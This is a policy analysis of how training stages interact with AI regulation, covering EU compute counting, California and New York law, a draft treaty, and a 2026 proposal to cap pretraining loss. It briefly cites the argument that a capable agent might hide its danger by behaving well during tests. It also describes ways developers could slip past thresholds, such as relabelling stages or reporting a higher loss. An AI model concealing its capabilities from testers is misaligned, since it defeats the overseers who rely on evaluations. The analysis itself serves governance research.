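*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* tests how well earlier data prepares models for fine-tuning, judging them by their loss afterwards. The models have between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and each trained on 128 billion tokens, with specialised data mixed in from some point onwards. At the largest size, adding code lowered the loss on a Python dataset from 2.17 to 1.89, and adding mathematics lowered the loss on grade-school problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Specialised data that didn't match the fine-tuning subject helped little, and a general collection of instructions hardly helped at all.

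The gain was larger when the mid-training data used the same words and symbols as the fine-tuning data. This suggests that mid-training on agent trajectories would prepare a model well for fine-tuning on other agent trajectories, although the experiments did not include any.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why preparation should help. Let J_P be the loss on the pretraining data and J_T the loss on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning starts from weights θ₀ and moves in steps of size η. The amount by which it raises J_P, which measures how much the model forgets, is at most

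−η Σ ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + Lη (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

The first term is small or negative if the steps that improve the new task also suit the old data. In the second, L is a constant that reflects how sharply the pretraining loss curves, and J_T* is the lowest loss that fine-tuning could reach. The bracket is therefore the amount by which fine-tuning could still lower the loss. Mid-training can reduce it by supplying a better θ₀, so that a short round of fine-tuning is enough and the model loses less of what it already knew.

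Timing often mattered more than the share of specialised data. An 80 per cent share of code worked best when code was introduced early, but was much worse than 10 per cent when code was introduced after 105 billion tokens. A larger share also did not make up for a late start. Using 30 per cent code from 84 billion tokens onwards did worse than using 10 per cent from 42 billion, even though the model was trained on about 13 billion tokens of code instead of about 9 billion.

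The paper also compares mid-training with continued pretraining on code alone. A 160-million-parameter model whose training data was 20 per cent code from an early point reached a loss of 2.13 after fine-tuning. A model switched entirely to code after 83 billion tokens reached 2.22, despite having seen nearly twice as much code. The paper attributes the lower loss to the general data that mid-training keeps in the mixture. But the mid-training began 70 billion tokens earlier, so the early start could explain the result equally well.

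Runwal and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a 3-billion-parameter model, which did best when mid-training came last, after the model had learned to handle longer inputs. They warn that the result may only reflect the model being stronger by then. It is not settled when specialised data is best introduced, so a drafter should not assume that developers lose anything by moving it earlier.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how little early data RL may need. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, each set in a story such as a zoo or a school, and tested whether RL could carry the models' skill over to a new setting. It could not when problems from that setting made up none, or only 0.1 per cent, of the pretraining data. When simple problems from the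 new setting made up 1 per cent, RL worked even for problems ten times as long.

They also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. For problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, spending a fifth of it on RL and the rest on mid-training gave the best first-attempt results. For the hardest problems, which neither stage had covered, spending most of it on RL worked better. This is some of the best evidence that a ban on RL would hold back something earlier data cannot supply, although such tiny models and artificial problems are very different from real agents and their tasks.

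Agent studies from 2026 also support preparation:

- *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models with and without agentic data in pretraining. Both versions had the same introductory fine-tuning on agent tasks and then RL. With the agentic data, RL was more stable and reached a higher level.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that RL on agent tasks did nothing for an 8-billion-parameter model that was poor at them. A modest amount of fine-tuning first gave RL something to work with.
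- In *TrajLong* (2026), mid-training on search trajectories raised a 14-billion-parameter model's scores by 3 to 8 points on each of seven benchmarks after identical fine-tuning. The version without trajectories had no other mid-training in their place.
- *No Second Run* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model with 6.33 billion tokens of fine-tuning and no RL. It was competitive with fully post-trained models at repairing software and on a cybersecurity benchmark, though the paper presents this as a rough reference point.

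NVIDIA's *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* shows roughly how much fine-tuning mid-training can replace. After 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the original base model solved 55.9 per cent of a set of software bugs in several programming languages. A mid-trained copy solved 56.8 per cent after only 33 billion. On SWE-benchVerified, however, the mid-trained copy with 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning scored 1.8 points below the base model with 100 billion. The mid-training itself took another 100 billion tokens, which a limit on fine-tuning would not count.

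Preparation is therefore the best-supported of the three possibilities, and it is enough to defeat a rule that limits fine-tuning or bans RL alone. Partial replacement is also well supported. On one software benchmark, earlier data came close to fully replacing fine-tuning, but no study has shown full replacement of RL. A ban on all post-training would have a real effect, because the two open models that Qin and colleagues compared would solve roughly a third to a half fewer tasks without post-training.

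### Where the trajectories come from

The useful trajectories that developers move to an earlier stage often come from models that have themselves been through RL. The agentic data in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, for example, include trajectories from the developer's own RL runs. A supporter of restrictions could therefore accept the evidence above and still propose banning RL for every developer, at every stage. Without RL-trained agents to imitate, developers would have much less useful data to move to earlier stages.

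This objection is serious because, as Russo's example showed, imitating successes improves a model very little without new attempts, and a well-worded ban on RL would cover training on those attempts. Under such a ban, agents trained by imitation would probably stay near the level of the last agents produced with RL. But the proposal is no longer a stage-based rule, since it needs no boundary between pretraining and post-training. It also works only if it binds every developer whose trajectories others can obtain.

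It would also come late. NVIDIA's largest mid-training run on its 30-billion-parameter model used about 39 billion tokens of distinct trajectories and trained on each one only 1.28 times on average. Anyone who already has a collection of that size can prepare a model without running an agent.

A developer can add to the supply of training data by downloading a model with published weights and running it on new tasks, much as *daVinci-Dev* built tasks from public software projects and ran GLM-4.6 on them. A legislature could forbid training on the output of RL-trained models, but inspectors would then have to establish which model wrote each document. The ban would still slow progress beyond existing agents, which a drafter worried mainly about future systems might consider worthwhile.

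Records of human work can be collected without running an agent, but the evidence on their benefit is mixed. *daVinci-Dev* also trained its larger model on 69 billion tokens of pull requests without any trajectories. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.0 to 46.4 per cent after light fine-tuning, but only from 56.6 to 58.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the larger set of successful trajectories. NVIDIA fine-tuned its models heavily and found almost no benefit from human records on the same benchmark. These results are consistent with human records mainly making up for a shortage of later training, which a restriction would create.

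Even these records were not purely human, because a Qwen model had summarised the pull requests and rewritten programmers' vaguer notes on their changes. The light fine-tuning also depended on agent trajectories, most of them from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Simulated data further reduce the dependence on agents. Jiang and colleagues left out the only part of their tool-use corpus that contained trajectories from proprietary models. After the usual fine-tuning, the model mid-trained on the rest still did better on two benchmarks, including the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, than a model without mid-training. It did worse on a third, MCP-Universe. However, the models that generate such data have usually been through post-training, which may well have included RL. To answer the objection completely, researchers would have to repeat these experiments with data from a model that had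 never been trained with RL or on the outputs of a model that had. No such study appears to exist.

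## How laws and draft agreements count training

The laws that now govern the largest AI models in Europe and the United States place duties, such as documentation and safety testing, on developers that use more than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train a model. They do not forbid RL or any other kind of training. The threshold is usually set in floating-point operations, or FLOP. If only pretraining counted toward it, a developer could stay under it and do as much later training as it liked, so the laws have to specify which stages count.

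### What an agentic run adds to the total

For most language models, a good approximation of the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (another word for weights) that the model uses on each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when training works out how to change the weights.

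Take Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Alibaba family of models that Su and colleagues started from. It has about 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them on any one token. Alibaba pretrained it on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Now add 200 billion tokens of agentic data:

6 × 3.3 billion × 200 billion ≈ 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

The agentic run adds about 0.6 per cent to the total, and the full 300 billion tokens that Su and colleagues used would add 0.8 per cent.

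### One total for the whole model in the EU

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

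The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and always count compute that directly updates its weights. Mid-training, continual pretraining and RL therefore count, whatever they are called. The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as "general-purpose". Its developer must then document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Qwen3-30B-A3B is above the lower threshold and far below the higher one, whether or not the agentic run is counted.

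The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not legally binding, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

The guidelines define the "large pre-training run" as "the foundational training run conducted on a large amount of data" to build general capabilities. Smaller experiments may come before it, and fine-tuning or "other post-training enhancements" may follow. This definition combines order, scale and purpose, three of the criteria from the second section, but leaves out mid-training. A court would struggle to use it to decide when Alibaba's pretraining ended.

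In the European Commission's reading, a model's "lifecycle" begins when the large pretraining run starts, and everything the same developer does afterwards belongs to the same model. The end of the run has no legal effect, so a court would rarely need to decide where it falls. Before the run starts, developers should estimate the compute of all planned training. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer that moves trajectories from fine-tuning to mid-training changes neither the estimate nor its duties.

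The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30 per cent. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 per cent of the training compute is more than fifty times the compute of the agentic run, so a developer could accidentally omit the run and still have an acceptable estimate. The choice of formula can cause a larger error. The guidelines give C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters, only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Applying this formula to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is not dense and has 30.5 billion parameters, would give 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than nine times the correct figure. The guidelines' more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each, avoids this error.

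### When another company continues the training

The rule changes when a different company trains the model further. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version applies its test for a new model to such downstream companies but not to the original developer.

In principle, the downstream company becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge in advance, the European Commission offers an indicative criterion of whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original training. Even then, the company's duties to document the model and its training data cover only the modification.

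For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to training on 12 trillion tokens. The agentic run would have to be sixty times as long to reach that threshold. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model of this class. That is equivalent to about 1.7 trillion tokens, still more than eight times as many as in the agentic run.

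So if Alibaba does the agentic training on the 200 billion tokens, it must keep its documentation up to date. If another company downloads the weights and does the same training, it normally has no duties as a model provider, even though the resulting weights are identical. Here the European rules distinguish between companies rather than between stages of training.

The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, and says that few modifications are currently that large. This gives no reason to think that smaller ones change little. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities using far less than a third of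 the compute. Because the underlying test is significant change, the Commission could still decide that a small agentic training run had produced a new model. That is less likely given its published answers to common questions, where it says that companies become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third.

### Counting the data that models write

Recital 111 also includes the generation of synthetic data, which can take more compute than training on it. Suppose that an agent with 32 billion active parameters writes all 200 billion tokens. Writing takes only the two operations per parameter that a prediction needs, so the agent uses

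2 × 32 billion × 200 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

This is about three times the compute needed to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on the text. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate text that the developer discards. If a filter rejected 43.5 per cent of the output, as Su and colleagues' check did, the agent would have to write more, and the figure would rise to about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

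There are three large exceptions, the first of which concerns smaller models. Compute used for generation counts towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but for a model without systemic risk the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the weights. The agent's writing would then add nothing to the total. The annex has no separate rule for the attempts that a model generates during RL, and it is debatable whether they contribute "directly" to an update.

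Publicly accessible synthetic data are also exempt, because developers may not be able to tell them apart from other public text. A developer that downloads NVIDIA's published fine-tuning-style data therefore reports a lower total than one that generates the same text privately.

Finally, developers need not count the compute that trained a "parent" model used in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An agent may have gone through months of RL before it generated the trajectories used to train a new model, but none of that RL counts toward the new model's total. One argument for this exemption is that it avoids counting the same RL again for every model that learns from the agent, but it also leaves out the part of a model's history that matters most to a rule about agents.

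Developers may object that they cannot isolate the compute used for synthetic data. The same chips and models may generate training text, run tests and serve customers, and several new models may share one dataset. The Commission has partly answered this objection by allowing the 30 per cent margin, excluding evaluations and failed experiments, and asking developers to document their assumptions. It has not explained how to divide the compute for a shared dataset. A developer could count all of it for each model, which is simple but overstates the compute used for each, or divide it in some way that an official would then have to check.

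The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, mainly postpone the rules for high-risk uses and do not change the compute thresholds for models. The summary gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission issued them in July 2025, and the summary describes the same 10²³ threshold as those guidelines. There is thus no good evidence that the EU has changed how it counts training compute.

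### California and New York

The United States took longer to settle how its rules would treat later training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos observe in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

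California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, but only for models already trained with more than 10²⁶. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of such a model by exposing it to additional data, which also describes continual pretraining.

California's current law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, but it counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The same model can therefore be covered under one of the three texts and not another. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for RL. It was uncertain whether the executive order covered such a model. SB 1047 would not have covered it, because the model had not reached 10²⁶ operations before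 the RL began. SB 53 covers it, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

SB 53 does not name mid-training, but it counts such a stage either as part of the original run or as a material modification. Unlike the European rules, its list does not mention the generation of synthetic data. It also differs from those rules by adding later modifications to the original run, so a plain reading would require a company such as Cursor to include the compute that Moonshot used for the model Cursor started from. Cursor may not know that figure, and SB 53 has no counterpart to the Commission's fixed substitute.

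New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature originally passed also covered some models made by distilling a larger one, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Coverage under that clause depended partly on where a model's skills came from, which a count of operations does not measure.

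Including its agentic training run, Qwen3-30B-A3B used less than 1 per cent of the compute threshold in California's SB 53. The law places duties on the developers of the very largest models and was not meant to control how smaller models learn to act.

### A draft treaty with a lower limit for post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Members of its Technical Governance Team have drafted a treaty to prevent this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs outright:

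- Countries would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, give officials access to all its code and data, and obtain approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer could train without approval.
- For post-training, the prohibition would begin at 10²³ FLOP.

The limit for post-training is therefore a tenth of the general limit, and the treaty needs to define each stage. Pretraining is the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, "prior to any task-or domain-specific adaptation". It can include RL done before that adaptation. Post-training is any run after pretraining, as well as any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

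The second half of the definition of post-training works well. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with published weights. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they may be able to stop large modifications. For these models, the treaty defines post-training by date, regardless of what data a developer uses or what it calls the stage. According to the commentary, the lower limit was meant for these models.

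As drafted, however, the lower limit also applies to new models, and for them the first half of the definition matters. The treaty does not define "adaptation". A separate mid-training run on agentic data looks like adaptation to a kind of task, which would make it post-training. But if a developer spreads the same trajectories through the corpus from the start of training, adaptation does not begin at any later point. The early RL that Bansal and colleagues ran is just as hard to classify. It could be pretraining, because the definition allows RL, or post-training, because mathematics is a domain.

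Suppose a new model is the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B and trains on the same 36 trillion tokens of ordinary text, plus the 200 billion agentic tokens. If the agentic tokens count as pretraining, the whole run uses 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Countries may permit it, but inspectors see all the data, including the trajectories. If the agentic tokens count as a separate post-training run, that run uses 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and doesn't have to be reported. For a run of this size, the post-training label brings less scrutiny, even though the treaty's limit for post-training is stricter.

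With much more agentic data, classifying it as pretraining becomes the more lenient option. After the ordinary text, the developer could add about 14.5 trillion agentic tokens before pretraining reached 10²⁴ FLOP, while a separate post-training run could contain only about 5 trillion.

Article IV sets these limits for each run, and neither it nor the definitions provide for adding successive runs together. A cumulative clause like the European one would make the label much less important for new models. Scher and colleagues could still keep the lower limit for existing models, where the date alone determines the answer.

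Whether a run crosses the monitoring threshold also depends more on the model's size than on the amount of agentic data. Training the 72-billion-parameter model in *daVinci-Dev* on 42 billion tokens of pull requests took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require inspection. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B on seven times as many agentic tokens would take 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and require no inspection. An open model with 32 billion active parameters would take 5.8 × 10²² FLOP to train on 300 billion agentic tokens. Inspectors would have to approve that run, but the post-training limit would not prohibit it.

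Unlike the European and Californian thresholds, this treaty's inspection would let officials refuse a run because of its data, even if its compute were acceptable. Inspectors would compare the training code with a list of approved techniques, and the treaty's definition of training methods includes data curation and data generation. To refuse a run on these grounds, officials would need to be able to recognise agentic data.

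MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, but that the agreement uses compute because a developer can calculate it before training. It acknowledges that the effect of post-training compute on performance is uncertain. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, which is why the agreement would also restrict research on better training methods.

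### Gaps in compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways a developer can improve a model with little or no increase in the compute that a law counts. The first is fine-tuning, but they do not want regulators to count all of it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, and one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

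They propose to count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, in one run or several. Their reasoning starts from the loss. Measured losses vary by about 1 per cent by chance, so a regulator can be confident of a real improvement only if the loss falls by about 2 per cent. In a well-known set of experiments by DeepMind, the loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The increase in compute needed for a 2 per cent fall is then

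0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up.

By the same formula, the agentic run on Qwen3-30B-A3B would reduce the loss by less than 0.1 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Yet in NVIDIA's controlled comparison, adding about 10 billion tokens of trajectories to the mid-training mixture raised the score on real software bugs by 3 percentage points. The formula describes how more data of the same general kind improves the prediction of ordinary text, but not how a small amount of a different kind of data changes what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that drastically improved a model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, but they treat it as an exception. The experiments with agentic data suggest that such exceptions are common where a regulator cares about particular skills.

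The 15 per cent rule also makes the law's reach depend on where pretraining ends. For example, if the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer might use 9.5 × 10²⁵ on general text and 10²⁵ on agentic data. If the agentic data count as pretraining, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. If they count as fine-tuning, their compute is less than 11 per cent of the original amount, so it is excluded and the law does not apply. Adding the two amounts regardless of stage, as California does, avoids this problem.

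The second gap is the reuse of existing models. In distillation and two similar techniques from RL, a new model learns from an older one. Training on another model's trajectories is a form of distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these techniques can save up to about 90% of the compute. They suggest that regulators either lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU, or regulate the new model whenever the older model was above the threshold.

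The second remedy comes much closer to the concern about agents. It would cover any model that learned from trajectories written by an agent above the threshold, at whatever stage of training this happened. The Commission's guidelines took the opposite approach and exempted the compute of parent models. The remedy's serious practical problem is that so much training text now comes from large models that nearly every new model has learned from one to some extent. A regulator would have to decide how much of this text is enough for a new model to be covered.

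The other two gaps matter less for the line between stages. A developer can enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters, which takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training from scratch. It can also let a finished model use more compute on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. They propose lowering the threshold for enlarged models and converting the extra compute per request into an equivalent amount of training compute. The conversion would be difficult for agents, because the same model may use many thousands of times more compute on one request than on another.

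The table applies the four approaches to the 200 billion agentic tokens. For the treaty, it assumes a new model the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Approach | Included in pretraining | Later run by the same developer | Later run by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Counts; the developer documents the model | Counts; the developer updates the documentation | Below one third, so normally no duties as provider |
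| California (SB 53) | Counts; total far below the threshold | Counts; total far below the threshold | Counts; total far below the threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors review the whole run | No report | No report |
| Pistillo and Villalobos (15 per cent rule) | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |

Only California's method treats all three cases alike, although the European method does so for a single developer. Cumulative counting is therefore a workable solution to the problem of defining a stage. However, it doesn't show when agentic data moves into earlier training, because a token adds the same number of operations to the total whatever its content, about 20 billion in the case of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

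### Defining the agent instead

Cohen and colleagues instead propose banning capable long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition names no training stage, although they mainly have in mind reinforcement learning over long tasks. They argue that testing alone would not be enough because a capable agent might hide its danger by behaving well during tests. They would also strictly control the resources needed to build these agents.

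It is hard to tell from those words alone whether it covers a model trained only on agent trajectories. Such a model has learned to predict what the recorded agent would write next, and nobody has trained it to compare plans by their results. But if the agent usually chose plans that worked, a good imitation will usually choose them too, and the developer may well have designed the model for that purpose.

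Cohen and colleagues foresaw this case. They include algorithms that imitate trained long-term planning agents and leave out those that merely imitate humans. The answer then depends on who produced the records:

- The models in *daVinci-Dev* learned from trajectories by GLM-4.6. They qualify if GLM-4.6 does.
- A model trained only on pull requests that people wrote does not qualify, however closely they resemble trajectories.
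- NVIDIA's mid-training mixture contains both kinds, with about four times as many tokens of human software changes as of agent trajectories. The definition has no threshold for mixtures.
- It is unclear whether a model that learns from the invented software histories of Zeng and colleagues imitates an agent or a writer of stories about agents.

Cohen and colleagues also give no number for how long a horizon must be to count as long. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that repairs a program over several hundred steps, but may finish within an hour, has a long horizon.

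These difficulties do not depend on when the training takes place. A developer that moved GLM-4.6's trajectories from fine-tuning to the first day of pretraining would get the same answer. The controls on resources may be easier to apply than the ban itself. A large collection of trajectories from capable agents is plausibly one of the resources needed to build another agent, and an official could identify it before anyone trained a model on it.

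## The 2026 proposal to limit pretraining loss

Bans on fine-tuning or RL restrict the later stages of training, and developers can respond by moving data into earlier stages. In November 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss a limit on the first stage, pretraining. They could respond to this limit by doing more training in later stages. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the limit on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It would depend partly on pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting text it has not seen.

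*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the central paragraph, in which Pachocki asks for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Developing a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning would be enough, for example. Developers would then agree on the next limit. People at OpenAI quickly added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

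### What OpenAI measured

Log-perplexity is the same as loss, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, and for GPT-3.5 and later models it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Public text would be a worse test because the training corpus may already contain it.

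overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If these are averages per token in natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 48 per cent for the unreleased model. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the year's breakthroughs in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

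Loss has advantages as the basis for a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before RL begins, rather than waiting to test the finished system. It may also be a better guide to ability than compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law begins to apply.

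*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki names. Companies' figures are hard to compare. A given loss doesn't correspond to any particular test of danger. The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach. If that floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about an eighth.

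Losses are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two companies' models predict a line of code equally well, with a total error of 12. A company that divides the line into 12 tokens reports a loss of 1.0, and one that divides it into 16 reports 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic first. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix this. The companies would also need a common test, since each currently tests on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily.

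### The steep fall in 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, the independent evaluator METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the older rate.

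In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. If so, much of the drop is a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

A change in the training data could also produce such a drop. The test consists of code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on this test could fall faster than their loss on other text. Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's chart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

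Other companies' models provide some evidence against Ord's objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, using code, web text and miscellaneous documents written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly. This suggests that a code test needn't be badly misleading, although it can't rule out a shift in OpenAI's own data. Developers often increase the share of code in mid-training, so how misleading the test is for OpenAI's models depends partly on whether the company's measurements come before or after any such stage.

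### Similar losses, different abilities

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but named three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from RL.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports. The OpenAI and Claude losses come from different code and are not comparable with each other.

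| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But the scores are for finished models, so they also reflect anything else that changed after the loss was measured, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

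Anthropic's newer models show a smaller reversal. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

Improvements in loss and capability scores have also sped up at different times. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. But midway through that period, the best models' scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast, mainly because of OpenAI's reasoning models, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running forum thread begun in 2024. In 2026 the loss began falling seven times as fast, but METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores, according to 机器之心. No fixed formula could have converted loss into a capability score over those years.

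Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when the loss stays the same, using the formula

score ≈ a + b × loss + c × release date

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the 19 models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026. The rate of improvement at a fixed loss, c, was 6.9 points a year. Open-weight models at the frontier improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of that pace remained at a fixed loss (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the result carried over to the leading closed models, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

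Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over to a real cap. Companies could shift the money saved on pretraining to RL, and c might rise. But c might also fall as RL on the same base model yielded less and less, since experiments by Runwal and colleagues suggest that the result of RL depends heavily on the starting model.

### An incentive to report a higher loss

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies normally try to lower their loss, but a company close to the limit would benefit from a higher figure. Ordinary design choices affect the measurement, including how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, the training objective, and how closely the format of the test text matches that of the training text. Some can raise the loss without weakening the model after RL. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because customers don't pay for a low loss and a worse figure does the company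 almost no harm. A poor score on capability tests does much more harm, since the company has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The loss on such a token is −log 0, which is infinite, so a single Z in the test would make the average loss infinite too.

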